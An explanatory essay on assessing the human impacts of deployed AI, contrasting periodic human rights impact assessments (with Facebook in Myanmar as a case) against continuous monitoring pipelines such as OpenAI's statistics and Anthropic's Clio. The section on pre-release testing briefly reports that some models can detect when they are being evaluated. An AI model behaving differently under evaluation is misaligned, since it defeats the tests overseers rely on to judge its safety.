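# Continuous and Periodic Assessment of the Human Impacts of Deployed AI Systems

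## What human impacts are and the two ways of assessing them

People encounter AI systems when they ask a chatbot about a symptom, apply for a job through a hiring tool, scroll a social media feed or ride in a driverless car. A human impact is a change in people's lives, such as in their health, income, rights, relationships or beliefs, caused by the use of such a system. Companies, regulators and researchers can assess these impacts in two main ways once a system is in use.

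In a periodic (or "episodic") assessment, a team studies the system for a limited time, usually through interviews, documents and expert judgement, and writes up its findings. It may repeat the study a year or two later. In continuous monitoring, software or staff repeat a measurement automatically or at short intervals for as long as the system runs. The measurements usually draw on complaints, records of outcomes, and usage data, meaning the conversations, clicks and ratings that the system records.

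### A reply, a belief and an action

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets, since his readings are now normal. The chatbot replies that he can. This is bad advice, because the tablets are probably keeping his readings normal.

The reply is an instance of model behaviour, and anyone with access to the model can test for it by asking the same question many times. System performance is separate. The service may be fast and reliable, and the model may score well on medical exams. Neither model behaviour nor system performance determines what happens to the man. He may not believe the reply, or he may believe it but keep taking the tablets because his wife insists, or he may stop taking them and his blood pressure may rise for years before anyone notices. The human impact begins with the change in his belief and includes what he does and how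 his health is affected. It can also extend to his wife, who never used the chatbot. Human rights practitioners use the term "rightsholder" for anyone whose rights a system may affect, whether or not they use it.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, made a similar distinction, using misinformation as an example. Capability tests measure how often a model produces false statements. Studies of people using the system are needed to find out whether those statements deceive anyone, because that depends on who reads them and how the product labels them. A third layer of study covers effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in shared media. The team collected the evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI up to October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities.

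That habit persists, sometimes in work described as measuring impact. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten leading models on 809 metrics across 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. A language model plays the user in every conversation, and an LLM judge (a language model that applies written criteria) scores the transcript. The benchmark can show that a model tends to give the man bad advice, but not whether he would stop taking his tablets, because no real people take part.

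This matters because one step does not reliably predict the next. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested one of the links. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to support and sign real petitions. In the second experiment, participants were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero, although a test with so few versions could miss a moderate correlation. The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence. Prompting the AI to pack the conversation with facts ranked among the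 best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but last for getting signatures.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later study, found that AI was better than human persuaders both at changing attitudes and at getting people to donate real money. For the donation test, however, the researchers gave the AI a strategy that earlier work had found effective at producing action. The study therefore does not show that an AI's score for changing attitudes can substitute for its score for changing behavior.

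*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined both whether people follow AI advice and whether it affects their well-being. The study randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The replies were nearly all safe, but the advice group had no better lasting well-being than the control group. Measuring only the replies or only the uptake of advice would not have shown this.

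### Why testing before release leaves the question open

Developers test models before release, and these tests can catch the bad reply about the tablets, but they have several limits even as tests of behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that most tests take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Testers also have to guess what people will ask. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for general-purpose systems whose abilities vary with the prompt and the tools attached.

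The larger difficulty is that some effects take time to develop. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's primary effects (its immediate outputs) from the secondary effects those outputs have in everyday life and the tertiary effects that build up over longer periods. Their example is "AI psychosis", the psychological harm linked to over-reliance on chatbots, which they attribute to patterns of interaction over time and not to any single output. Before release, a developer could run a trial like that of Luettgau and colleagues, with real people and a follow-up, but it would cover only one conversation per person, while the man with the tablets may have been consulting his chatbot every evening for months.

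### Where the two practices came from

Periodic assessment developed largely from environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental consequences of major projects before going ahead, and many countries adopted similar laws. The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) applies a comparable procedure to people's rights. Assessors identify and rank a product's effects, partly by consulting the people whose rights are at stake. HRIAs became more common after the United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The method suits a dam or a mine, which has a site, an opening date and neighbours to interview. A chatbot has none of these, and its developer may change it every few weeks. The Guiding Principles describe the duty to look for harm as ongoing, but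 an HRIA still typically produces a report tied to a particular date.

Continuous monitoring grew out of two earlier practices. One is software operations, which monitors the system itself. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software developers were settling on DevOps, which builds automated testing into the whole life of a program. MLOps later did the same for machine learning, and according to Schwartz and colleagues, its tools concentrate on technical stability, response times and drift in the data. The other practice is pharmacovigilance, which monitors how medicines affect patients after approval. It expanded after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes adapting this model to AI by comparing people's use of a system with a normal level for their age group.

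### Three choices that usually come as a bundle

Outside experts tend to carry out periodic assessments using qualitative evidence, while companies tend to carry out continuous monitoring using counts from their own data. But how often to assess, whether to collect qualitative or quantitative evidence, and who does the assessment are separate decisions, so other combinations are possible.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation in a proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The proposal covers how companies use AI internally, but its scheme also applies to assessing human impacts. It separates how evaluators gather information (from computer systems, staff or documents) from how long an assessment lasts (fixed, flexible or continuous) and when visits happen (on a schedule, in response to an event or unannounced).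 The paper notes that nuclear power and banking already have onsite inspection. US nuclear plants have resident inspectors, government employees who work at the site all year, so outsiders inspect the plants continuously and in depth.

Other unusual combinations exist too:

- **Numbers, once a year.** New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an annual audit, in which an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and race. Researchers can work to the same rhythm. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), they surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later.
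- **Words, from a standing panel.** For *Adults Media Lives 2025* (2025), the UK communications regulator Ofcom filmed interviews with a panel of 20 people. It returns to the same participants each year, and so can see how a new job or a divorce changes their use of media.
- **Words, in bulk.** For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations with users of its chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic now also surveys users in their own words, at intervals short enough to catch changes as they emerge.

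The Character.AI survey, which questioned participants at two points a year apart, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, by way of less contact with other people. Periodic surveys thus found a slow effect, although *The Watchtower Imperative* claims that continuous monitoring is "uniquely capable" of observing harms that accumulate, such as dependency. The study lost almost two thirds of its participants between surveys, a real weakness that the researchers tried to correct for statistically.

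The word "continuous" is used loosely. The guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommend continuous monitoring from release to retirement, but allow it to be real-time, periodic or event-triggered, depending on the risk. A trigger is an event or threshold that starts a new or deeper assessment, such as a sudden rise in complaints about drug advice.

### What NIST found in March 2026

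The NIST report surveys what practitioners think is missing and does not test any monitoring method. Rao and colleagues drafted a set of categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from outside government, and one for 157 people, who also vetted the draft categories. These figures add up to 216 participants, although an appendix puts the total at over 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

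It arrives at six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each to the man and his tablets.

| Category | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do answers about medicines get worse after an update? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Do replies arrive, and how fast? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Does the man understand the reply, and does he check it? |
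| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Can an outsider make the chatbot give false drug advice? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and standards | Does the service follow the rules on health advice? |
| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide effects on people | Could the advice lead many patients to stop treatment? |

Only the human factors and large-scale impacts categories deal directly with human impact, and both look underdeveloped. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which, according to the report, may mean that researchers have neglected it. For large-scale impacts, the report lists the definition of metrics for human benefit as a gap, and one participant asked "how to define impact?" The report covers only an AI system and the components it directly interacts with. It leaves out economic trends and societal indicators,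 such as a national rise in untreated high blood pressure.

The report does not settle when or how often monitoring should happen. Participants asked "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also wondered whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events. Another question in the literature is when re-evaluation can stop. The report's definition of monitoring includes any measurement after release, even a one-off field study, so it does not support continuous measurement in particular.

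### Terms for judging an assessment, and the disputed points

An indicator is a number tracked over time to stand for an impact, and its validity is how well it measures that impact. Time spent with a chatbot is a convenient but possibly invalid indicator of dependence. According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, longer sessions may reflect healthy use among adults but unhealthy attachment among teenagers.

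Prevalence is the share of people, conversations or decisions in which something occurs, and the choice of unit can greatly change how common it appears. Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. The share of participants who would have seen at least one such message if a filter had not caught it was about ten times higher, at 0.96% (22 of 2,302).

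Coverage is the share of affected people and types of effect that an assessment can capture. Depth is how much it shows about each case, including the causes and what the event meant to the person. A scan of every chat log would cover all the users who asked about their tablets, but not what they did after closing the app. An hour with the man might reveal that the tablets made him dizzy and that he could not get a doctor's appointment. Schwartz and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which close local studies produce rich insights that are hard to compare between sites. Anthropic describes the opposite problem. It says it built its AI interviewer because its earlier research showed a great deal about what people use Claude for and far less about how Claude's outputs affect them.

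Advocates of periodic assessment and of continuous monitoring disagree on five points.

1. **Whether the numbers measure harm.** A falling count of bad replies may or may not mean that fewer people come to grief.
2. **How quickly a harm comes to light.** The detection delay is the time between the start of a harm and the moment an assessment reveals it. An annual study can be many months late, but a daily count of the wrong thing may never reveal the harm at all.
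3. **Who is missed.** Usage data leave out the man's wife, and interviews leave out whoever the assessors did not think to invite.
4. **What each approach costs.** Participants in the NIST workshops named expense as a reason why organisations may avoid monitoring, and skilled interviewers are not cheap either.
5. **Whether anyone acts on the findings.** The law obliges some organisations to assess their systems, which is no guarantee that they will publish the results or change the product.

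## The case for periodic, in-depth assessment

The main argument for sending assessors to talk to people at length is that nobody can count a harm before knowing it exists, and the people who suffer it are often the first to know. Advocates also argue on moral grounds that a benefit to some people does not cancel a violation of someone else's rights, so a single total for a system's impact is misleading. They add that a company has a duty to listen to the people whose lives it changes. The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is an attempt to put these arguments into practice.

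### The steps of an HRIA

BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, published a detailed example in 2018, its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* of Facebook in Myanmar. Myanmar had come online within a few years, and about 20 million people there used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. An algorithm ranked the posts each user saw. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and critics accused Facebook of letting hatred of them spread. Facebook commissioned and paid for the assessment, which ran from May to September 2018, but BSR kept control of the text.

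The first step is to set the scope. BSR chose one country and concentrated on Facebook and its Messenger app, with less attention to Instagram and WhatsApp. It started with every right in the main international treaties, because a business can affect any of them, and narrowed the list to seven priorities: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. The final list did not include land and labour rights, which often come up in HRIAs.

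In the document review, the assessors read Facebook's policies, Myanmar's laws and earlier human rights reports. One law allowed up to three years in prison for defaming or "disturbing" someone over a telecommunications network, and the authorities had prosecuted at least 61 people for online speech in the year to May 2017. For some users, the worst consequence of a post could be prosecution, which Facebook's records would not necessarily show.

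Next, the assessors identify the rightsholders. BSR looked for the people at greatest risk, such as activists, women and ethnic minorities, and gave less attention to the average user. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently, and consulted around 60 "rightsholders and stakeholders". These included human rights defenders and local charities but also government representatives and foreign investors, so fewer than 60 were people at risk. BSR kept their names confidential for their safety. It also interviewed Facebook employees.

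The assessors then rate the severity of each impact they have found. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles, severity depends on an impact's scale (how serious it is for the person), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can put it right. If only a few people follow the chatbot's bad advice about blood pressure tablets and one of them has a stroke, the scope is small but the scale is large, and that person may never fully recover.

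BSR also judged how likely each impact was over the next five years. It based its recommendations partly on attribution and leverage. Attribution is whether the company causes the harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through its products. Leverage is the company's power to change the situation. The table summarizes BSR's ratings for two of the seven rights.

| Factor | Security, for example when hate speech stays online | Freedom of expression, for example when Facebook removes a legitimate post |
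|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some of the 20 million users, still a large number | All users |
| Scale | Severe, with lives at risk | Not severe by comparison, but significant during elections |
| Remediability | Facebook can remove the post, but someone may already be hurt | Facebook can often restore the post |
| Likelihood | High, and already happening | High for occasional mistakes |
| Attribution | Linked, through what users post | Contributes, when it removes a post in error |
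| Leverage | Real, but limited by the country's politics | Real over its own mistakes, weaker over the government |

BSR ranked the security risk first because people could die, even though more users faced the risk to free expression. It explained its reasons in words and published no scores. The Guiding Principles support this order because they call for a company that cannot deal with everything at once to begin with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irreversible.

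The assessment ends with recommendations. Some of BSR's were general, such as adopting a human rights policy. Others were practical and came from the interviews, such as letting the staff who review reported comments see the whole thread instead of a single comment. Facebook could comment on the draft before BSR finished it. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), the record of a US symposium, describes the same sequence, from severity and likelihood to attribution and leverage, so the procedure has changed little.

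Follow-up is the last step and the easiest to neglect. BSR wrote that carrying out its recommendations mattered far more than the assessment, and it advised Facebook to review the findings periodically as the country and the product changed. The United Nations principles go further and call for new assessments "at regular intervals": before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch or a policy change, when conditions shift, such as when social tensions rise, and periodically in between. Under the principles, companies should also track whether their response is working, using qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from the people affected. A strict reading would require a new assessment of a chatbot almost every time its developer releases a new model.

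### What the interviews in Myanmar revealed

Many people in Myanmar bought their phones from shops that had already installed Facebook and opened an account for them. The buyers did not know their own usernames and passwords, and BSR learned that some shop owners used them to extort money from customers. In Facebook's records, a shop owner logging in to a customer's account might look like any other login. An engineer in California would have to suspect the practice before searching for it, and had little reason to suspect it.

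Other local habits affected what the company's numbers meant. Most people passed on a post by copying its text into a new one instead of using the "share" button, so a count of shares would understate how far a rumour had spread, and removing the original would leave the copies in place. Many users were thought to run between two and six accounts at once, and young adults often shared passwords, so an account did not reliably correspond to a person. Facebook could correct for some of this, but only once someone had pointed out the problem. Interviewees suggested, for example, using software to search for copied text.

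Self-censorship was even harder to detect in usage data. Activists, women and members of minorities told BSR that threats and harassment had silenced them or made them careful about what they posted. One interviewee said that Facebook activity was now "closing freedom of expression, rather than increasing it". Total use of Facebook in Myanmar kept growing, so a company that watched only usage figures would have concluded that people were speaking more freely, which was true of many users but not of those most at risk.

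Facebook did measure its work against hate speech. Warofka (2018) writes in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, the company's announcement of the report, that Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content for hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This probably reflects a real improvement in detection. But the percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it leaves out those that both users and software missed. It also doesn't show what happened to the people the posts attacked.

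The interviews showed that shop owners extorted people, but not whether this affected hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. They also could not establish how much violence Facebook had caused. BSR acknowledged that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood", although others had linked posts to violence. The assessment was good at identifying kinds of harm and explaining how they came about, but much weaker at measuring their scale.

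### Too late and too mild?

The harshest criticism came from Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a post on an international law blog, which called the report "anodyne" and asked whether it was too little, too late. Its main complaint was that BSR focused on the future and barely examined what Facebook had already done. UN investigators had just described Facebook as an effective platform for spreading hate speech in Myanmar and criticised its slow response to complaints about threats, but BSR did not answer these criticisms. The post also noted that the Guiding Principles tell companies to "identify and assess" harmful impacts, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them.

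The criticism that the assessment came late is justified. According to BSR, local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. The assessment began about nine months after the army's campaign started, and Facebook published it in November 2018. Under the Guiding Principles, Facebook should have assessed its impacts before it expanded in Myanmar, and again when tensions rose. The delay shows that an HRIA depends on someone deciding to order one. It is not evidence that interviews are a slow way to find harm, since BSR finished in about five months.

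The complaints about content vary in strength. The change of verb matters little, because BSR did rate the severity of each risk. BSR also stated in its table on security that Facebook had a direct link to harms it had not caused or contributed to, although Opinio Juris claimed that the report never considered this. The complaint about past harm is stronger. BSR noted that many of the risks "have happened in the past and are happening today", but used this mainly to judge whether they would happen again. It had ruled out fact-finding about past violations at the start. A forecast of risks is useful to the company but does little for a family that has already lost someone, and under the Guiding Principles, harm that has already occurred is a matter for remedy.

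Neither BSR nor Facebook seems to have replied directly to the blog post. In the announcement, Warofka, a product policy manager at Facebook, conceded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, and reported that it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the languages of Myanmar. Warofka said only that the company was looking into the proposed human rights policy. BSR's own conclusions were more diplomatic than some of its interviewees were, one of whom thought Facebook cared more about "repairing its reputation on Capitol Hill" than about Myanmar. Still, BSR printed that remark in a report that Facebook had paid for.

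### From one country to generative AI

More recent assessments apply the same steps to less clearly defined subjects. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, published by BSR in February 2025, covers everyone from the companies that develop generative AI to the people who type in prompts. BSR argued that the entire chain needs assessing because choices at each point affect the others. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, for example, the cause may lie in the model, in how a health company adapted it or in how the patient phrased the question.

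The evidence has also changed. In Myanmar, BSR met people at risk. For the 2025 assessment, it drew on desk research, interviews with industry stakeholders from across the chain, and unpublished assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out over the previous two years. This broader view can show who could prevent a harm, but it is less likely to reveal details like the phone shops, which BSR found by studying one country closely. The product assessments are more likely to contain such details, but outsiders cannot read them. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, found that even technology companies that claimed to carry out appropriate HRIAs rarely disclosed what these covered, which groups they considered or what they found.

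One exception is the HRIA that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published on how AI and machine learning interact with its projects. The Foundation announced it under the title *Making sure AI serves people and knowledge stays human*. It studies the place of a technology within an existing service, rather than a country or an industry.

Practitioners have also become more explicit about the method's limits. *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, the consultancy BSR's guidance for companies, describes the assessment of AI products as more qualitative than quantitative and says that such assessment does not replace technical assessment. An interviewer can learn that a hiring tool humiliated an applicant, but an assessor needs data to find out whether the tool rejects disabled applicants more often than others.

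Assessors now use AI themselves. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, accepts that AI can be useful in human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) but argues that a human assessor must do more than write good prompts. An assessment needs to detail how effects differ by gender, ethnicity, age or type of employment. A model that predicts impacts from existing documents may speed up desk research, but it would have missed the extortion in phone shops if nobody had yet written about it.

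### Why the EU method refuses to average

The EU's AI Act creates a related procedure, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the FRIA to a checklist. But without some structure, assessments are hard to compare or challenge.

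*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one possible structure. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, prepared the note for the European Commission's research directorate in May 2026, but the Commission does not treat it as official guidance. It advises researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI, so it deals mainly with planned projects, although it describes its method as aligned with the AI Act. Mantelero had already led a working group that developed a FRIA model in Catalonia. An interview with the region's data protection authority, APDCAT's *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, argues for trying the model on real systems.

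The assessor first lists the rights that the system could affect. An AI tool for personalised medicine, for instance, may threaten both the right to health and the right to non-discrimination if some groups are missing from its data. For each right, the assessor then estimates the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity for them and the difficulty of putting it right. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), a report on the note, summarises these four factors. The first two determine the likelihood and the last two determine the severity. Each is rated low, medium, high or very high.

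The method then combines likelihood and severity in a matrix, where the assessor looks up the result for each right instead of multiplying numbers. The assessor does not average these results or add them into a score for the whole system. The method differs slightly from the UN criteria, which count the number of people affected as part of severity. Under both, a harm can be very severe even if it affects few people.

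To see the effect of averaging, suppose a bank is choosing between two versions of an AI tool that decides who gets a loan. Version A refuses almost every applicant from one ethnic minority but has few other faults. Version B has moderate faults throughout. The bank converts the ratings into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and averages them.

| Right | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
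| Non-discrimination | Very high (4) | Medium (2) |
| Consumer protection | Medium (2) | Medium (2) |
| Data protection | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Private and family life | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Effective remedy | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| **Average** | **1.8** | **2.0** |

Version A appears safer, although it shuts a whole community out of borrowing. The bank could improve its score further by adding five low-rated rights to the list. This would raise the total from 9 to 14 but lower the average from 1.8 to 1.4, without changing anything for the applicants the bank refuses.

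The numbers are also arbitrary, so the ranking depends on the choice of scale. "Very high" is worse than "low", but the labels don't imply that it is four times as bad. If the four levels counted as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, version A would average 202.6 and version B only 10, and the ranking would reverse.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also uses credit scoring to argue against adding up rights, and criticises methods that do so. The argument is legal as well as mathematical, because each right protects a person independently. A bank's good handling of personal data does not weaken the complaint of an applicant who suffers discrimination. Similarly, under the United Nations principles, what a company does to support human rights "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" elsewhere in its business.

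This is a strong argument against averages but a weaker one against numbers in general. If a bank reported only the highest rating for each version, version A would get 4 and version B would get 2, and the discrimination would be visible. Rights also still have to be compared, even if they are not added up. BSR ranked security above free expression, and Facebook has to weigh the two whenever it decides whether to remove a post. The method does rule out offsetting a grave harm with unrelated good results, so anyone who prefers version A has to defend the discrimination openly and cannot point to a score of 1.8.

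### What consultation adds

Principle 18 of the United Nations text asks companies to consult potentially affected groups directly, while taking account of language and other barriers. If that is impossible, they should turn to independent experts such as human rights defenders. Consultation is partly meant to make the assessment accurate, since affected people know things that the company does not. But advocates would want it even if it turned up no new facts. When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person has a claim to be heard by those responsible, much as a defendant does in a trial where the evidence already seems clear.

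Consulting local people can change how an assessor rates harms, as well as which harms are listed. Many people outside Myanmar worried that Facebook would remove too much legitimate speech. Most of the local people BSR consulted were more concerned about their safety, and one explained that "our proximity to offline harm is much greater". An assessor working from documents in London or Washington could easily have ranked these concerns in the opposite order.

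Interviewing 60 people, some of whom spoke for organisations, does not give 20 million people a hearing, so the moral claim is only partly satisfied, however well the interviews go. The claim also supports listening more than it supports any particular timetable, since a right to be heard does not imply that the listening should stop after five months. A study with a beginning and an end does have practical advantages. Assessors who start again from the full list of rights can notice that last year's questions no longer fit, whereas a team that tracks a fixed set of indicators may never have occasion to ask. A final report also gives the company recommendations that it has to accept or reject.

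### How much depends on the assessor

Critics object that a different team might have reached different ratings. On the same scale, one assessor may call a risk "high" because it is worse than most, while another may reserve the word for danger to life. The United Nations principles describe severity as relative to the other impacts the company has identified, so the rating of one impact can depend on which others were found.

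A single judgement in an assessment can determine whether a company is expected to help remedy a harm. BSR decided that Facebook was linked to the security risks in Myanmar but did not cause or contribute to them. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a harm should help provide a remedy, while one that is only linked to it need not provide one itself. Yet BSR also described how Facebook's algorithm ranked the posts that people saw. Another assessor could reasonably have argued that ranking a hateful post higher contributes to its effects, in which case Facebook should have helped provide a remedy for the victims.

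Evidence on how often assessors disagree is scarce. Mantelero sensibly recommends that assessments report the level of agreement among participating experts, but gives no figures. The 2026 note includes a disclaimer that reviewers may well assess very similar projects differently, but this concerns the EU's ethics reviews in general, and the note does not measure how often it happens.

Measuring how consistent the ratings are would be straightforward. Two teams could rate the same system separately and compare their answers. Suppose they agreed on 12 of 20 rights, or 60%. With four levels to choose from, two people picking at random would agree about 25% of the time. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47. A value of 1 would mean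 perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. It would also matter whether the teams differed between "high" and "very high" or between "low" and "very high", and whether they had interviewed the same people.

Advocates reply that numerical methods involve judgement too. Someone has to choose the scale and the weights, as the bank did in the example, and readers may not notice that a choice was made. An assessment in words gives reasons that others can dispute. The Myanmar report partly supports this. Because BSR published its reasons for each rating, a reader can check its critics' claims and find that one was wrong, or question BSR's view that Facebook did not contribute to the violence.

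But this defence works only when the assessor publishes the reasons, and it does not make the ratings consistent. If assessors differ predictably, a company can hire a lenient one, and the published reasoning may still look sound. Using more than one team, or asking the people interviewed to comment on the ratings, would make this harder to do.

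## The case for continuous measurement

BSR's report on Myanmar described Facebook as it was in the summer of 2018. Advocates of continuous measurement object that an AI system can change a great deal before anyone repeats such a study. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards. The estimated drop from the mid-August version was 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and about 80% in those that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot. Assessors who interviewed users that August would have described a chatbot that behaved quite differently by the end of October.

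How people use a system also changes. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), most people who used Claude a year earlier were chatting with it, whereas they now increasingly give it long tasks. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) notes that users adapt to a system, new groups start using it, and the institutions around it change. Some changes are easy to overlook because nothing breaks. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a measurement that switches from feet to yards somewhere in the data. A machine learning model may keep making predictions from the wrong numbers.

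Interviews can also miss harms that are rare but affect many people. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people, yet assessors who interviewed 60 users at random would have about a 9% chance of meeting anyone in that group. BSR looked for the people at greatest risk instead of choosing interviewees at random. That works when assessors can tell who those people are, but someone who is planning suicide may have told only the chatbot.

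A single figure is also hard to interpret. Some people in any large population are in distress, so the 0.15% does not show whether ChatGPT makes anyone's distress worse. A series of figures can show whether the share is rising and whether it changed when the company released a new model. Anthropic used to base each edition of its Economic Index on a seven-day sample, and now samples some conversations every day. It found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have overstated how often people usually ask about tax, while one from May would have missed the days when bad tax advice could do the most damage.

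### From a conversation to an alert

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives the kind of advice that the man with high blood pressure received. Its monitoring system might work like this, with invented numbers:

1. The software draws a random sample of 100,000 of the day's conversations.
2. It removes names, addresses and other personal details.
3. A classifier, which is a program that labels each item, picks out the 2,000 conversations about prescribed medicines. An LLM judge then marks those in which the chatbot advised someone to stop a medicine without seeing a doctor.
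4. The software adds up the marks and finds 60, or 3% of the conversations about medicines.
5. It compares this with a baseline, the average for the previous month, which was 1.5%, or 30 conversations a day.
6. If the count is above a threshold, the software alerts a member of staff.

The threshold has to allow for chance variation. If the true rate were still 1.5%, the daily count would vary around 30 with a standard deviation of about 5.4 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.015 × 0.985). A threshold three standard deviations above the baseline would be about 46, so a count of 60 would trigger an alert and a count of 40 would not.

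OpenAI runs the first four steps on ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) is a regularly updated set of statistics based on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Software strips personal details from the messages, and classifiers then label them, for example by whether the user is asking for information, wants a task done or is expressing a feeling. OpenAI says its researchers did not read the messages. The series leaves out accounts managed by businesses, and it describes how people use ChatGPT but does not measure whether that use helped them.

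Basir's proposal focuses on the last two steps. It would require designers to translate each of their values into an indicator and a limit. For a tool that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first, one indicator is the false-negative rate, the share of urgent cases that the tool wrongly rates as less urgent. Basir would limit the gap in this rate between any two groups of patients. If the limit is five percentage points and the tool misses 8% of urgent cases among men and 10% among women, the gap is within the limit. If the rate for women then rises to 14%, the gap becomes six points and triggers a response the hospital has agreed in advance, such as requiring more human review or restoring the previous version. A governance board sets the limits and can change them. The proposal illustrates this design with worked examples, which explain how an alert could lead to action but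 do not show that it would.

An alert also doesn't show what caused the change. More people may be getting bad advice about medicines because of a model update, or because a news story about side effects has changed the questions they ask. Schwartz and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, diagnosing and acting, in which automated signals are only one part. They also want monitoring to stop short of surveilling individuals.

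### How Clio finds topics that nobody listed

The system in the example counts something the company already suspects. But the case for interviews rests on harms that nobody has thought to look for, like the extortion in Myanmar's phone shops. Anthropic built a tool that partly answers this objection. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool sorts conversations into groups without starting from a list of topics.

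Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation. Software can count some directly, such as the number of turns. A language model, instructed to omit anything private, supplies others, such as the task the user wanted help with.

The next step is clustering. Clio turns each short task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "Can I stop taking my tablets?" and "Do I still need my blood pressure medicine?" share few words but should have similar embeddings. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into groups, placing each one in the group whose average is closest to it.

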